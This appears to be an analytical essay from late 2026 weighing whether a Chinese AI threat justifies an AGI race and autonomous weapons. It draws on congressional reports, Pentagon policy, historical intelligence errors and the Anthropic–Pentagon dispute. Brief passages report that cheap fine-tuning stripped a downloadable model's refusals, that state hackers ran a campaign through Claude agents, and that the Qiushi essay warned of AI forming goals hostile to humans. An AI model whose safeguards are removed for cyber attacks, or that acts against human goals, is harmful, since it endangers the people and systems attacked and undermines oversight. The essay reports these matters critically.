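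The evidence for the rival threat is strongest in cyber attacks. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee wrote that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in this field. They cited an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model builds complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which its American maker had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is close to Barry's six or seven months. The important change is that anyone can download the Chinese model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees reported that work costing about $4,400 cut the model's refusal rate from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. In a controlled test by Epoch, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the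 Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

The threat is real, and it came sooner than most of the 2021 commission's forecasts required. But anyone with a few thousand dollars can pose it, not only the Chinese state. American labs were ahead the whole time, and their lead gave defenders about half a year to prepare but did not stop the capability from spreading.

### How much China takes from American models

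The House committees traced much of China's apparent progress to the distillation of American models, in which developers ask a strong model many questions and train their own model on the answers. Distillation is a standard technique, but American officials object when developers use fraudulent accounts, hide their locations or breach the American companies' terms of use.

The main public evidence is a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies named six firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. They wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. SCSP adds Anthropic's count of at least 44.8 million suspicious exchanges through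 about 49,000 accounts. Although Anthropic competes with these firms and so has an interest in the accusation, it also has the logs of the exchanges.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but R1 came out months before either model. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out only in September 2025, after that period. These inconsistencies don't refute the general finding, but they are a reason not to rely on the details.

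The larger dispute is about how much of China's progress distillation explains. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, cites an American official who said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, told the House China committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese labs' achievements. SCSP, which is alarmed by the practice, concedes that benchmark scores cannot distinguish home-grown gains from copied ones. Distillation's share of the progress is therefore unknown, although it is unlikely to be small if the agencies are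 even roughly right.

The House Select Committee on the CCP went further in its April report, concluding that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without imported equipment and memory chips, restricted American chips rented through other countries, and stolen model capabilities. If so, the United States could hold China back by protecting the technology it already has, which would cast doubt on the no-alternative premise.

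Copying also changes what an American lead achieves. Suppose American labs will reach some dangerous capability in 12 months, and Chinese companies will copy it three months later. If the American labs double their speed, they get there in six months and the Chinese companies in nine instead of 15. Defenders still have three months' warning, but the threat arrives six months sooner. The American lead on benchmarks grows, because the labs now make twice as much progress in three months. That helps a government that wants dominance but hurts one that wants time to repair its power grid. If the government instead kept the labs at their original speed and blocked enough copying to stretch the delay to nine months, Chinese companies would take 21 months to reach the capability.

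The committees' proposal for an American open-weight alternative is in tension with their finding. The model might win back customers from Moonshot and Alibaba, but Chinese developers could download it. The committees would have to accept that, or keep the model too weak for copying to matter.

If Chan is right that Chinese labs can do much of the work themselves, guarding American models would slow China less, and the United States would lose more of its lead by slowing down.

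### What Beijing is aiming at

The case that there is a state race to AGI starts with China's 2017 national plan, in which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese officials have funded that goal. The House committees described state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power keeping loss-making developers in business.

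Chinese company leaders have been more explicit than their government. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has long called AGI his goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke of going beyond it to superintelligence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of recent Chinese statements, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI a very plain idea. jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Wu's speech is an exception.

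Chinese state policy has a different focus. The "AI Plus" programme, which the State Council issued in August 2025, aims to put AI into factories, hospitals, shops and government offices. Its main target is for adoption of new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

China's effort also seems too dispersed for a crash programme. The country has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). A state racing in earnest with a tenth of the world's new computing capacity would presumably concentrate its chips on one or two of these projects. It would also probably not let its leading companies publish their best weights. The House committees noted that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.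 Such restrictions would be better evidence of a race than speeches are.

In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that AI could form goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

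The essay is at least as good evidence that people near the leadership now take very powerful AI seriously as it is that Beijing wants restraint. A government that takes such AI seriously may decide to build it. Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some loss-of-control risks before the essay appeared, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September. After meeting Xi in November, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, though the short Chinese record of the meeting gave little more detail.

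On the public evidence, several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the state supports them as part of an industrial policy with other aims. This falls short of the race Helberg described in 2024, and Lovely pointed out that the commission's own report did not document such a race. China could still pose a threat, because a company could reach AGI without any order from Beijing, and Beijing could then take control of the result.

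### What the Chinese armed forces buy and use

The Pentagon's yearly reports on Chinese military power describe a plan for "intelligentized" warfare, with AI at every level of command. They list uses such as drones, intelligence analysis, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns. The December 2025 edition adds that China's language models have narrowed the gap with the leading American ones. Much of this describes what the Chinese army wants or is developing, but readers can easily mistake it for a list of what the army already has.

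*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), an independent study by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown's CSET, examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020 and estimated that China's People's Liberation Army spent more than $1.6 billion a year on such systems. The contracts covered intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition for autonomous vehicles. A 2025 CSET study collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, many of them to companies and universities outside the traditional defence industry. The army is clearly buying AI for a wide range of uses, and its purchases are much the same as the Pentagon's.

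It is unclear whether China's military AI works. In a 2024 study of Chinese defence journals, Sam Bresnick of CSET found experts complaining about poor data, weak testing and systems that commanders could not trust. American officers have the same complaints. Publishing them may mean that China's military is behind, or only that it is candid about its problems. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no combat record to show how well its systems perform.

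The procurement studies are limited because the most sensitive contracts are secret and a purchase order cannot show that a system ever reached a unit. The evidence on general-purpose models is more recent. SCSP found documented state use of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, mostly from 2025 and 2026, but only indirect ties for Moonshot and MiniMax. The House committees devoted an annex to Zhipu and the army's cyberspace force.

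The clearest public cases of Chinese operators using largely autonomous AI come from espionage. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had run most of a hacking campaign with AI agents. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and argues in the same paper for "cyber overmatch", so its account needs independent confirmation. The 2025 campaign is good evidence of Chinese intent and skill, but because the hackers used Claude, an American model, it does little to show that the danger comes from any Chinese lead.

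No comparable public case shows China fielding autonomous weapons that American forces could counter only with autonomous weapons of their own. Chinese contracts include drones and target-recognition software, so such weapons are possible. But the firm claim in the 2021 commission's draft, which the final report dropped, would still need better evidence today.

### The missile gap, and a bomb that came early

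American intelligence agencies have both overestimated and underestimated rivals' weapons. The missile gap is the best-documented overestimate. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, the agencies had to guess how many intercontinental missiles it would build.

| Date of the estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 possible in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
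| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |

Even the last figure was too high. The true number was about four. The early estimates were wrong mostly because analysts calculated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce and assumed that Soviet leaders would want to produce that many. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country turned out missiles like sausages. But the first Soviet model was so clumsy and expensive that he had decided to wait for a better one. The estimates fell when satellites began photographing the launch sites. Kennedy was in office by then, and his administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

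The parallel with AI is closest when officials infer a rival's aims from its capabilities. China's leaders may not have ordered the development of AGI even if the country's engineers could build it, and a chief executive who promises superintelligence may be addressing investors.

US intelligence agencies have also underestimated rivals. On 1 July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, but most probably by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one eight weeks later. Analysts had underestimated both its uranium supplies and how much its spies had taken from Los Alamos. Estimates of Chinese AI could fail in the same way, because a rival that copies can advance much faster than its own research suggests. The agencies also underestimated the Soviet missile force after once exaggerating it. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense,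 said there was no sign that Moscow wanted a force as large as America's. Within about five years, the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles than the United States.

Citing only the missile gap is therefore selective, because the record includes underestimates of rivals as well as overestimates. Overestimating China may lead officials to start a dangerous and unnecessary programme, while underestimating it may leave the country without a defence. Hardening networks is worth doing whichever error officials make, unlike a crash programme for AGI.

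### Talk of a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, even before any real race existed. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was only weak evidence that the Chinese state was racing to build AGI, and that Americans might bring about such a race by acting as if it already existed.

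Talk of a rival threat has become common. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, Senator Jim Banks said that no contest matters more for America's future than beating China in AI (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Companies have reasons to encourage such talk. Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI supplied testimony for a 2025 House report accusing its competitor DeepSeek of unlawful copying. Krasodomski (2026, *Is AI really getting out of control?*) takes Anthropic's warnings seriously but objects to using them as a pretext for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

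The main objection to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that Beijing's present plans are a poor guide to its future ones. Aschenbrenner argued in his 2024 essay that China's leaders would mobilise once they saw what AGI could do, whatever Americans called the competition. The *Qiushi* essay gives that view some support, since the leadership's own journal now discusses an intelligence explosion. Critics can also point out that the two countries are competing over chips, customers and weapons, and that using a less dramatic word for the competition would not change that.

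Neither side has shown how much American rhetoric matters. Testing Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim properly would require finding Chinese decisions that followed American rhetoric and not American actions, which is hard because the two usually come together. Chip controls probably did more than any speech to convince Beijing that Washington wanted to hold it back. His argument about evidence, that competing over many things is not the same as racing to AGI, is stronger than his argument about rhetoric because it holds even if the rhetoric has no effect. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) similarly criticizes the claim that China will surely catch up, which spreads because it is simple, although the outcome may depend more on revenue than on ability.

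### What classified evidence could change

Several of the documents have classified annexes, as does the House committees' report. Secret evidence is unlikely to change the assessment of released models, which anyone can test, but it could completely change the assessment of Beijing's aims. Examples would be an intercepted order to build AGI or proof of a hidden data centre holding a large share of China's best chips. On military use, a tested weapon that picks its own targets and is already with combat units would be stronger evidence than any number of contracts.

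The classified evidence could also make the threat look smaller. In the late 1950s the best evidence against the missile gap was secret because it came from U-2 spy planes, and Eisenhower would not reveal it to answer his critics. Officials who say the public would worry more if it saw the files may be right, but the existence of a classified annex is not evidence that they are.

Congress seems unsatisfied with the evidence it has on China's AI. A House draft bill would order the State Department to compare Chinese and American AI systems within 180 days. Dang's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities* describes this as the first such review. Moylan proposed yearly Commerce Department reports on China's advanced AI in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

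## Whether fast attacks make autonomous defences necessary

The 2021 commission also claimed that people cannot keep up with attacks at machine speed. The public evidence on Chinese autonomous weapons is thin, but anyone can check the missile speeds, distances and times on which this claim depends. The times are very different for missiles, drones and cyber attacks.

### Missiles against ships

A missile that skims the waves stays below a ship's horizon for most of its flight. The ship's radar can first detect it at a distance of about 4.12 × (√*a* + √*m*) kilometres, where *a* is the height of the antenna and *m* the height of the missile, both in metres. With the antenna at 15 metres and the missile at 5, that is about 25 kilometres.

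The crew has less time than the missile takes to cover that distance, because an interceptor has to fly out and meet it. If the interceptor travels at 1 kilometre per second and must hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship, it has to launch at least 5 seconds before the missile comes within 5 kilometres.

Before the launch, the crew must complete five steps that might take 35 seconds in total: confirming that the radar contact is real (5 seconds), ruling out a friendly or civilian aircraft (10 seconds), reporting to the officer in charge (5 seconds), waiting for a decision (10 seconds) and passing on the order (5 seconds).

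| | Missile at 0.3 km/s | Missile at 1 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first sight to impact | 83 s | 25 s |
| Time left to launch an interceptor | 62 s | 15 s |
| Margin after the crew's 35 seconds | 27 s to spare | 20 s too late |
| Time to impact from 1.5 km away | 5 s | 1.5 s |

An officer can approve each shot at the slower missile, but the crew would be too late against the faster one even if they worked twice as fast.

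The US Navy automated these steps decades ago. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980, finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. Its range is only about 1.5 kilometres, which leaves too little time for a person to usefully approve each burst. With Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, the crew can either approve every launch or let the system fire at whatever meets conditions they set in advance, such as speed, height and heading, while operators watch and can stop it. Both can therefore work as autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition, although neither needed modern AI to do so.

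In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark. The crew had left the ship's Phalanx gun, which can detect and shoot at missiles automatically, on standby. They did not fire back, and 37 sailors died. In January 2024 the Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile. For fast missiles at short range, the inadequacy premise (that defences relying on human reactions are too slow) and the remedy premise (that autonomous defences can fix this) both hold.

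Earlier warning is a partial alternative to autonomous defences. By the same formula, a radar aircraft at 8,000 metres could see the missile from almost 380 kilometres away, which gives the ship's crew more than six minutes even if the missile travels at 1 kilometre per second. The real range is shorter because waves make a low missile hard to pick out. Navies also cannot keep an aircraft over every ship.

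### Drone swarms

Small attack drones are much slower than missiles, but defenders usually detect them later. A drone that flies at 40 metres per second and appears on radar 2 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. A gun crew that needs 10 seconds per drone can stop five in that time, so if 20 arrive together, 15 get through.

A swarm is mostly a problem of numbers, and four crews could stop all 20 attackers. A defender can add people and guns or use software that lets each person handle more targets, and the choice depends largely on cost. Adding officers, however, would not speed up a single decision about a supersonic missile.

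According to the Ukrainian air force, Russia launched 810 drones at Ukraine on the night of 6–7 September 2025, and the defenders shot down or jammed 747 of them (92 per cent). The long-range type flies at about 180 kilometres an hour, so it takes an hour and 40 minutes to cover 300 kilometres. Ukraine relied mainly on human crews with guns, missiles, jammers and interceptor drones. The drones that got through could still kill people, but the night's figures are not evidence that human decisions were too slow.

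### Cyber attacks

The security company CrowdStrike measures how long intruders take to move from the first computer they enter to others on the same network. Among criminal groups, the average fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. An alert analyst has time to do a lot during an average intrusion but almost nothing during the fastest. CrowdStrike sells automated defences, so it benefits from the alarm these figures cause, but the figures come from intrusions it observed.

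Automated attacks were fast long before modern AI. In January 2003, infections by the Slammer worm initially doubled every 8.5 seconds and reached most vulnerable computers within ten minutes. The AI agents in the Chinese campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 often made several requests a second.

Many defenders have the more basic problem of not noticing the intruder. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, found that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 had been inside for a median of 11 days before anyone detected them. Faster reactions would not have helped during that time, but better detection would have, and software can provide it while leaving the response to people.

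Automatic responses are easier to justify in cyber defence than anywhere else, because most of them are reversible. If a program wrongly cuts a laptop off from the network, a technician can reconnect it. But they can still cause harm. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

### What Pentagon policy already allows

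The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The latest public edition is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons differ in who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A missile that steers itself into the formation its operator chose is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that searches for any tank of a certain model is autonomous. The directive also gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example of a group, so an officer who picks out one incoming drone swarm and lets software divide up the shots is arguably using a semi-autonomous weapon. This means that even defending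 against dozens of drones may not require autonomy as the Pentagon defines it.

The Pentagon must design both kinds of weapon so that people can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate", as *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) also notes. In 2018 the US government told other countries that the word was deliberately flexible. The standard does not require a human "in the loop" for every shot. An officer may exercise the required judgment by deciding to switch a Phalanx gun to automatic, perhaps hours before it fires.

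More specific clauses require a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for more input. The Pentagon also requires realistic tests against an enemy that adapts. But it defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so it accepts some risk of hitting the wrong target.

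An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

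The most relevant exemption covers systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks". An operator must supervise these systems, and they may engage only equipment, not people.

The missile timings can justify automation under conditions close to these. An object flying at 1 kilometre per second just above the waves towards a warship is almost certainly a weapon, so identifying it takes little judgement. The danger is seconds away, the defence covers a small area, and someone can switch it off. The argument from speed therefore supports a kind of automation that American policy has long permitted, and is not in itself a reason to relax that policy.

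The argument from speed does not extend to most offensive weapons, because the attacker usually chooses when to strike and can spend hours selecting targets. Some targets allow less time, such as a mobile missile launcher that drives away ten minutes after it appears. The argument also does not justify putting general-purpose AI agents in charge of weapons. A frontier model that reasons for ten seconds would use up two-thirds of the time for launching an interceptor at the faster missile. Such models are more useful for finding and repairing software flaws before an attack, when people have days or weeks to check their work.

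The directive has two large gaps. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, so its safeguards do not cover an AI agent that hacks back at an intruder. It also "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and does not cover early research, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, said in 2023, according to Breaking Defense. The reviews are also secret in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to name the weapons that had gone through them.

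### The case for going further

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some senior defence officials have said the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Stated that simply, the argument is weak, because countering an autonomous weapon does not necessarily require another autonomous weapon. A gun that shoots down a drone works equally well whether a person or a program chose the drone's target.

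A better argument for autonomy combines jamming, the number of drones needed and planning by AI. In a war over Taiwan, Chinese jammers might cut the links between American drones and their pilots. The United States might also need thousands of drones at once, far more than it has pilots. And if Chinese commanders used AI to find targets and coordinate attacks within minutes, American staffs that took hours might always be responding to a situation that had already changed. A force that required a person to approve every target could then lose its drones, and perhaps the war, while its opponent's machines kept fighting. The United States would have to develop autonomous weapons before such a war, since nobody can build, test and learn to use them after the fighting starts.

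Jamming is a good reason for some autonomy, though often a limited kind. A pilot can choose a target and let software steer the drone over the last stretch after the link fails. Under the directive, such a drone is still semi-autonomous. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that this guidance could raise the hit rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Russia and Ukraine also fly drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which radio jammers cannot block.

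These solutions fail when nobody can choose the target before the link is lost. A missile that flies 500 kilometres at 0.3 kilometres per second takes about 28 minutes. In that time a ship doing 30 knots can move more than 25 kilometres, so the missile has to find it again by itself. This is a serious argument for letting machines search, but an officer can still choose which warships the missile looks for. The search becomes riskier if a ferry may have sailed into the area.

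The Pentagon tried to act on the argument about numbers through its Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger forces. The title of Bajak (2023), *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, suggests that a programme on that scale can bring forward decisions about whether people or machines choose targets. Yet a large drone attack does not have to be autonomous. In June 2025 Ukraine struck Russian bomber bases with 117 drones, each with its own pilot, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky.

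Software can also do the flying and leave the choice of targets to people. If each drone needs one 30-second decision during a 30-minute flight, an officer could in theory handle 60 drones, and 10,000 drones would need about 170 officers. The real number would be higher because many decisions would come at once, but even five times as many would be about 850 people, which an army can provide. Large numbers of drones are therefore a strong reason to automate flying and a weaker one to automate the decision to attack.

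Planning by AI is harder to answer because it speeds up an entire campaign. A commander can have AI draft the plans and still approve them, but the approval may become a formality. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised this concern at a hearing in September 2026. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day and a proper check takes one analyst 20 minutes. Checking them all would take 333 hours, or about 42 analysts on eight-hour shifts, so the limit in this example is staffing rather than human reaction time. A headquarters with only five analysts would approve targets it had barely looked at.

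### Errors, and errors that spread

The best evidence against wider autonomy comes from the defensive systems where autonomy is easiest to justify. In February 1991, as an Iraqi missile approached the battleship USS Missouri, the Phalanx automated gun on a nearby frigate fired at the cloud of metal strips the Missouri had released as a decoy. Several rounds hit the battleship, but nobody was hurt.

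The Patriot air defence system did far worse during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March its software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed the two men on board. A day or so later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar. On 2 April a Patriot unit tracked a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

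The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that the system's operation had been largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq had launched only nine ballistic missile attacks. If software mistakes just one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it will produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms will be false.

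People also make fatal mistakes under pressure. A human crew approved the shot at the Tornado. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. They believed it was descending towards them, although the ship's own data showed it climbing. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Army Ranger argues for human judgment, starting from a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, and the title is a reminder that soldiers misidentify people too. Having a person in the chain of decisions doesn't guarantee accuracy, but a person can sometimes notice that a situation makes no sense, and one soldier's mistake isn't repeated at once in every unit, as a software error can be.

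Offensive autonomy is more dangerous than a defensive gun like Phalanx because many weapons can repeat the same error. A faulty Phalanx endangers whatever comes near its ship, while a faulty program in 5,000 attack drones can make the same mistake in 5,000 places, which the enemy may reasonably take for a deliberate attack.

The stock market has shown how quickly automated systems can amplify each other's actions. On 6 May 2010 trading programs helped push American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. A futures exchange in Chicago paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The pause worked because every trader used the same exchange and had to obey its rules. Two hostile navies have no shared authority that could impose a pause, so each side would have to build one into its own weapons, or the two would have to agree on one.

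An enemy may also cause errors on purpose. In a June letter about the planned revision of Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons into hitting friendly forces or civilians. He also asked whether rivals might use such incidents to turn allied countries against hosting American bases. If they did, the United States could lose access to airfields it needed for later battles, even if the weapons had been effective in earlier ones.

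### The overdue revision

NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum of June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. As of early December, no new version appears to be public, so people outside the government can't tell what, if anything, the Pentagon has changed since the 2023 edition. The Pentagon published the earlier editions, so keeping a new one secret would itself be a significant change.

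Trump also ordered an annual review of the directive, which puts it on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The paper argues for a wider definition that treats the whole chain from sensor to shooter as a weapon system. That would close a loophole. If one program finds targets, another ranks them and a drone attacks those at the top of the list, each part may look harmless even though no human is involved at any step. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, proposes updating the existing definitions but keeping their structure.

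Congress may settle some of this by law. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June that would make the senior review law and spell out part of what "human judgment" requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses, and bar AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version leaves far more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

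The Senate draft would also depend heavily on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds. Requiring realistic tests would achieve little if the office had too few people to run them.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has publicly disagreed with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, over autonomous weapons. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes".

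Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current frontier models were not reliable enough to run them. He did not deny that rivals were dangerous, but he rejected the remedy premise of the defensive-necessity argument. On surveillance, he argued that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law does not yet account for this.

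The Pentagon replied that the law already forbids unlawful surveillance, and that a contractor should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also said the company's limits were an obstacle to greater autonomy for drone swarms and to Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, while China could be developing the same things.

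The argument from speed is strongest for missile defence, but missile defence does not seem to have divided the two sides. Anthropic said that every version of its proposed wording would have allowed its models to support missile defence. The unresolved question was about weapons for which reaction time is a much weaker justification.

On 27 February the Pentagon rejected the company's terms. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took this as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the Pentagon could refuse a supplier's limits and still set its own, although the administration had not yet shown what those would be.

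Trump and Hegseth then accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. The label went further than cancelling a contract, because it also restricted defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The government relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed.

- **California.** In August a federal judge found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported.
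- **Washington.** On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorized and necessary, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

After the September ruling, the Pentagon could continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic disagreed with the decision and said it was considering further review.

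The appeals court's reasoning concerns a supplier's power over software that the armed forces depend on. That is a legitimate worry whatever China does, but it does not show that the United States needs autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's claim that it needs Anthropic's unrestricted help also looks weaker after May 2026, when it announced agreements with eight other AI suppliers for its classified networks. With that many alternatives, it could have let the contract end without applying the label.

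### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new four-star headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, in a speech to troops at Quantico, Virginia. The reasons he gave, as reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), had little to do with human reaction times.

Hegseth presented the command as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. He said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt, and promised to link drone purchasing to combat use so that soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs could improve the drones quickly. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) likewise described the aim as fixing a purchasing system that lags behind the technology. Each armed service will set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational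 change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

The 2021 commission used "speed" to refer to attacks that unfold in seconds, whereas Hegseth mainly used it to refer to how long equipment takes to reach the troops, which can be years. The same shift appears in his counter-drone order of early October. A spokesperson for the task force in charge said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Slow purchasing is a real weakness, but the remedy is faster purchasing, which does not require removing the pilot from a drone.

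Cost is the other main reason. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, in a memo of 30 November, the officials planning the command gave its mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange". They have good reason to focus on cost. If a Patriot interceptor costs $4 million and the drone it destroys costs $35,000, the defender spends more than 100 times as much as the attacker. Cheap interceptor drones would help a great deal, whether or not a person chose their targets.

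Hegseth named the planning effort Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers with cheap longbows defeated a larger French army with more expensive armour. The comparison fits his argument about cost well, but it supports the case for autonomy less because the archers shot the arrows themselves.

The Senate committee proposed a robotics and autonomous systems command in June, so the idea had support in Congress before the speech. The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the headquarters working by 1 October. A new unified command needs legislation, but the memo says that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Meanwhile, no update to the rules on the command's most dangerous weapons has been published, three months after it was due.
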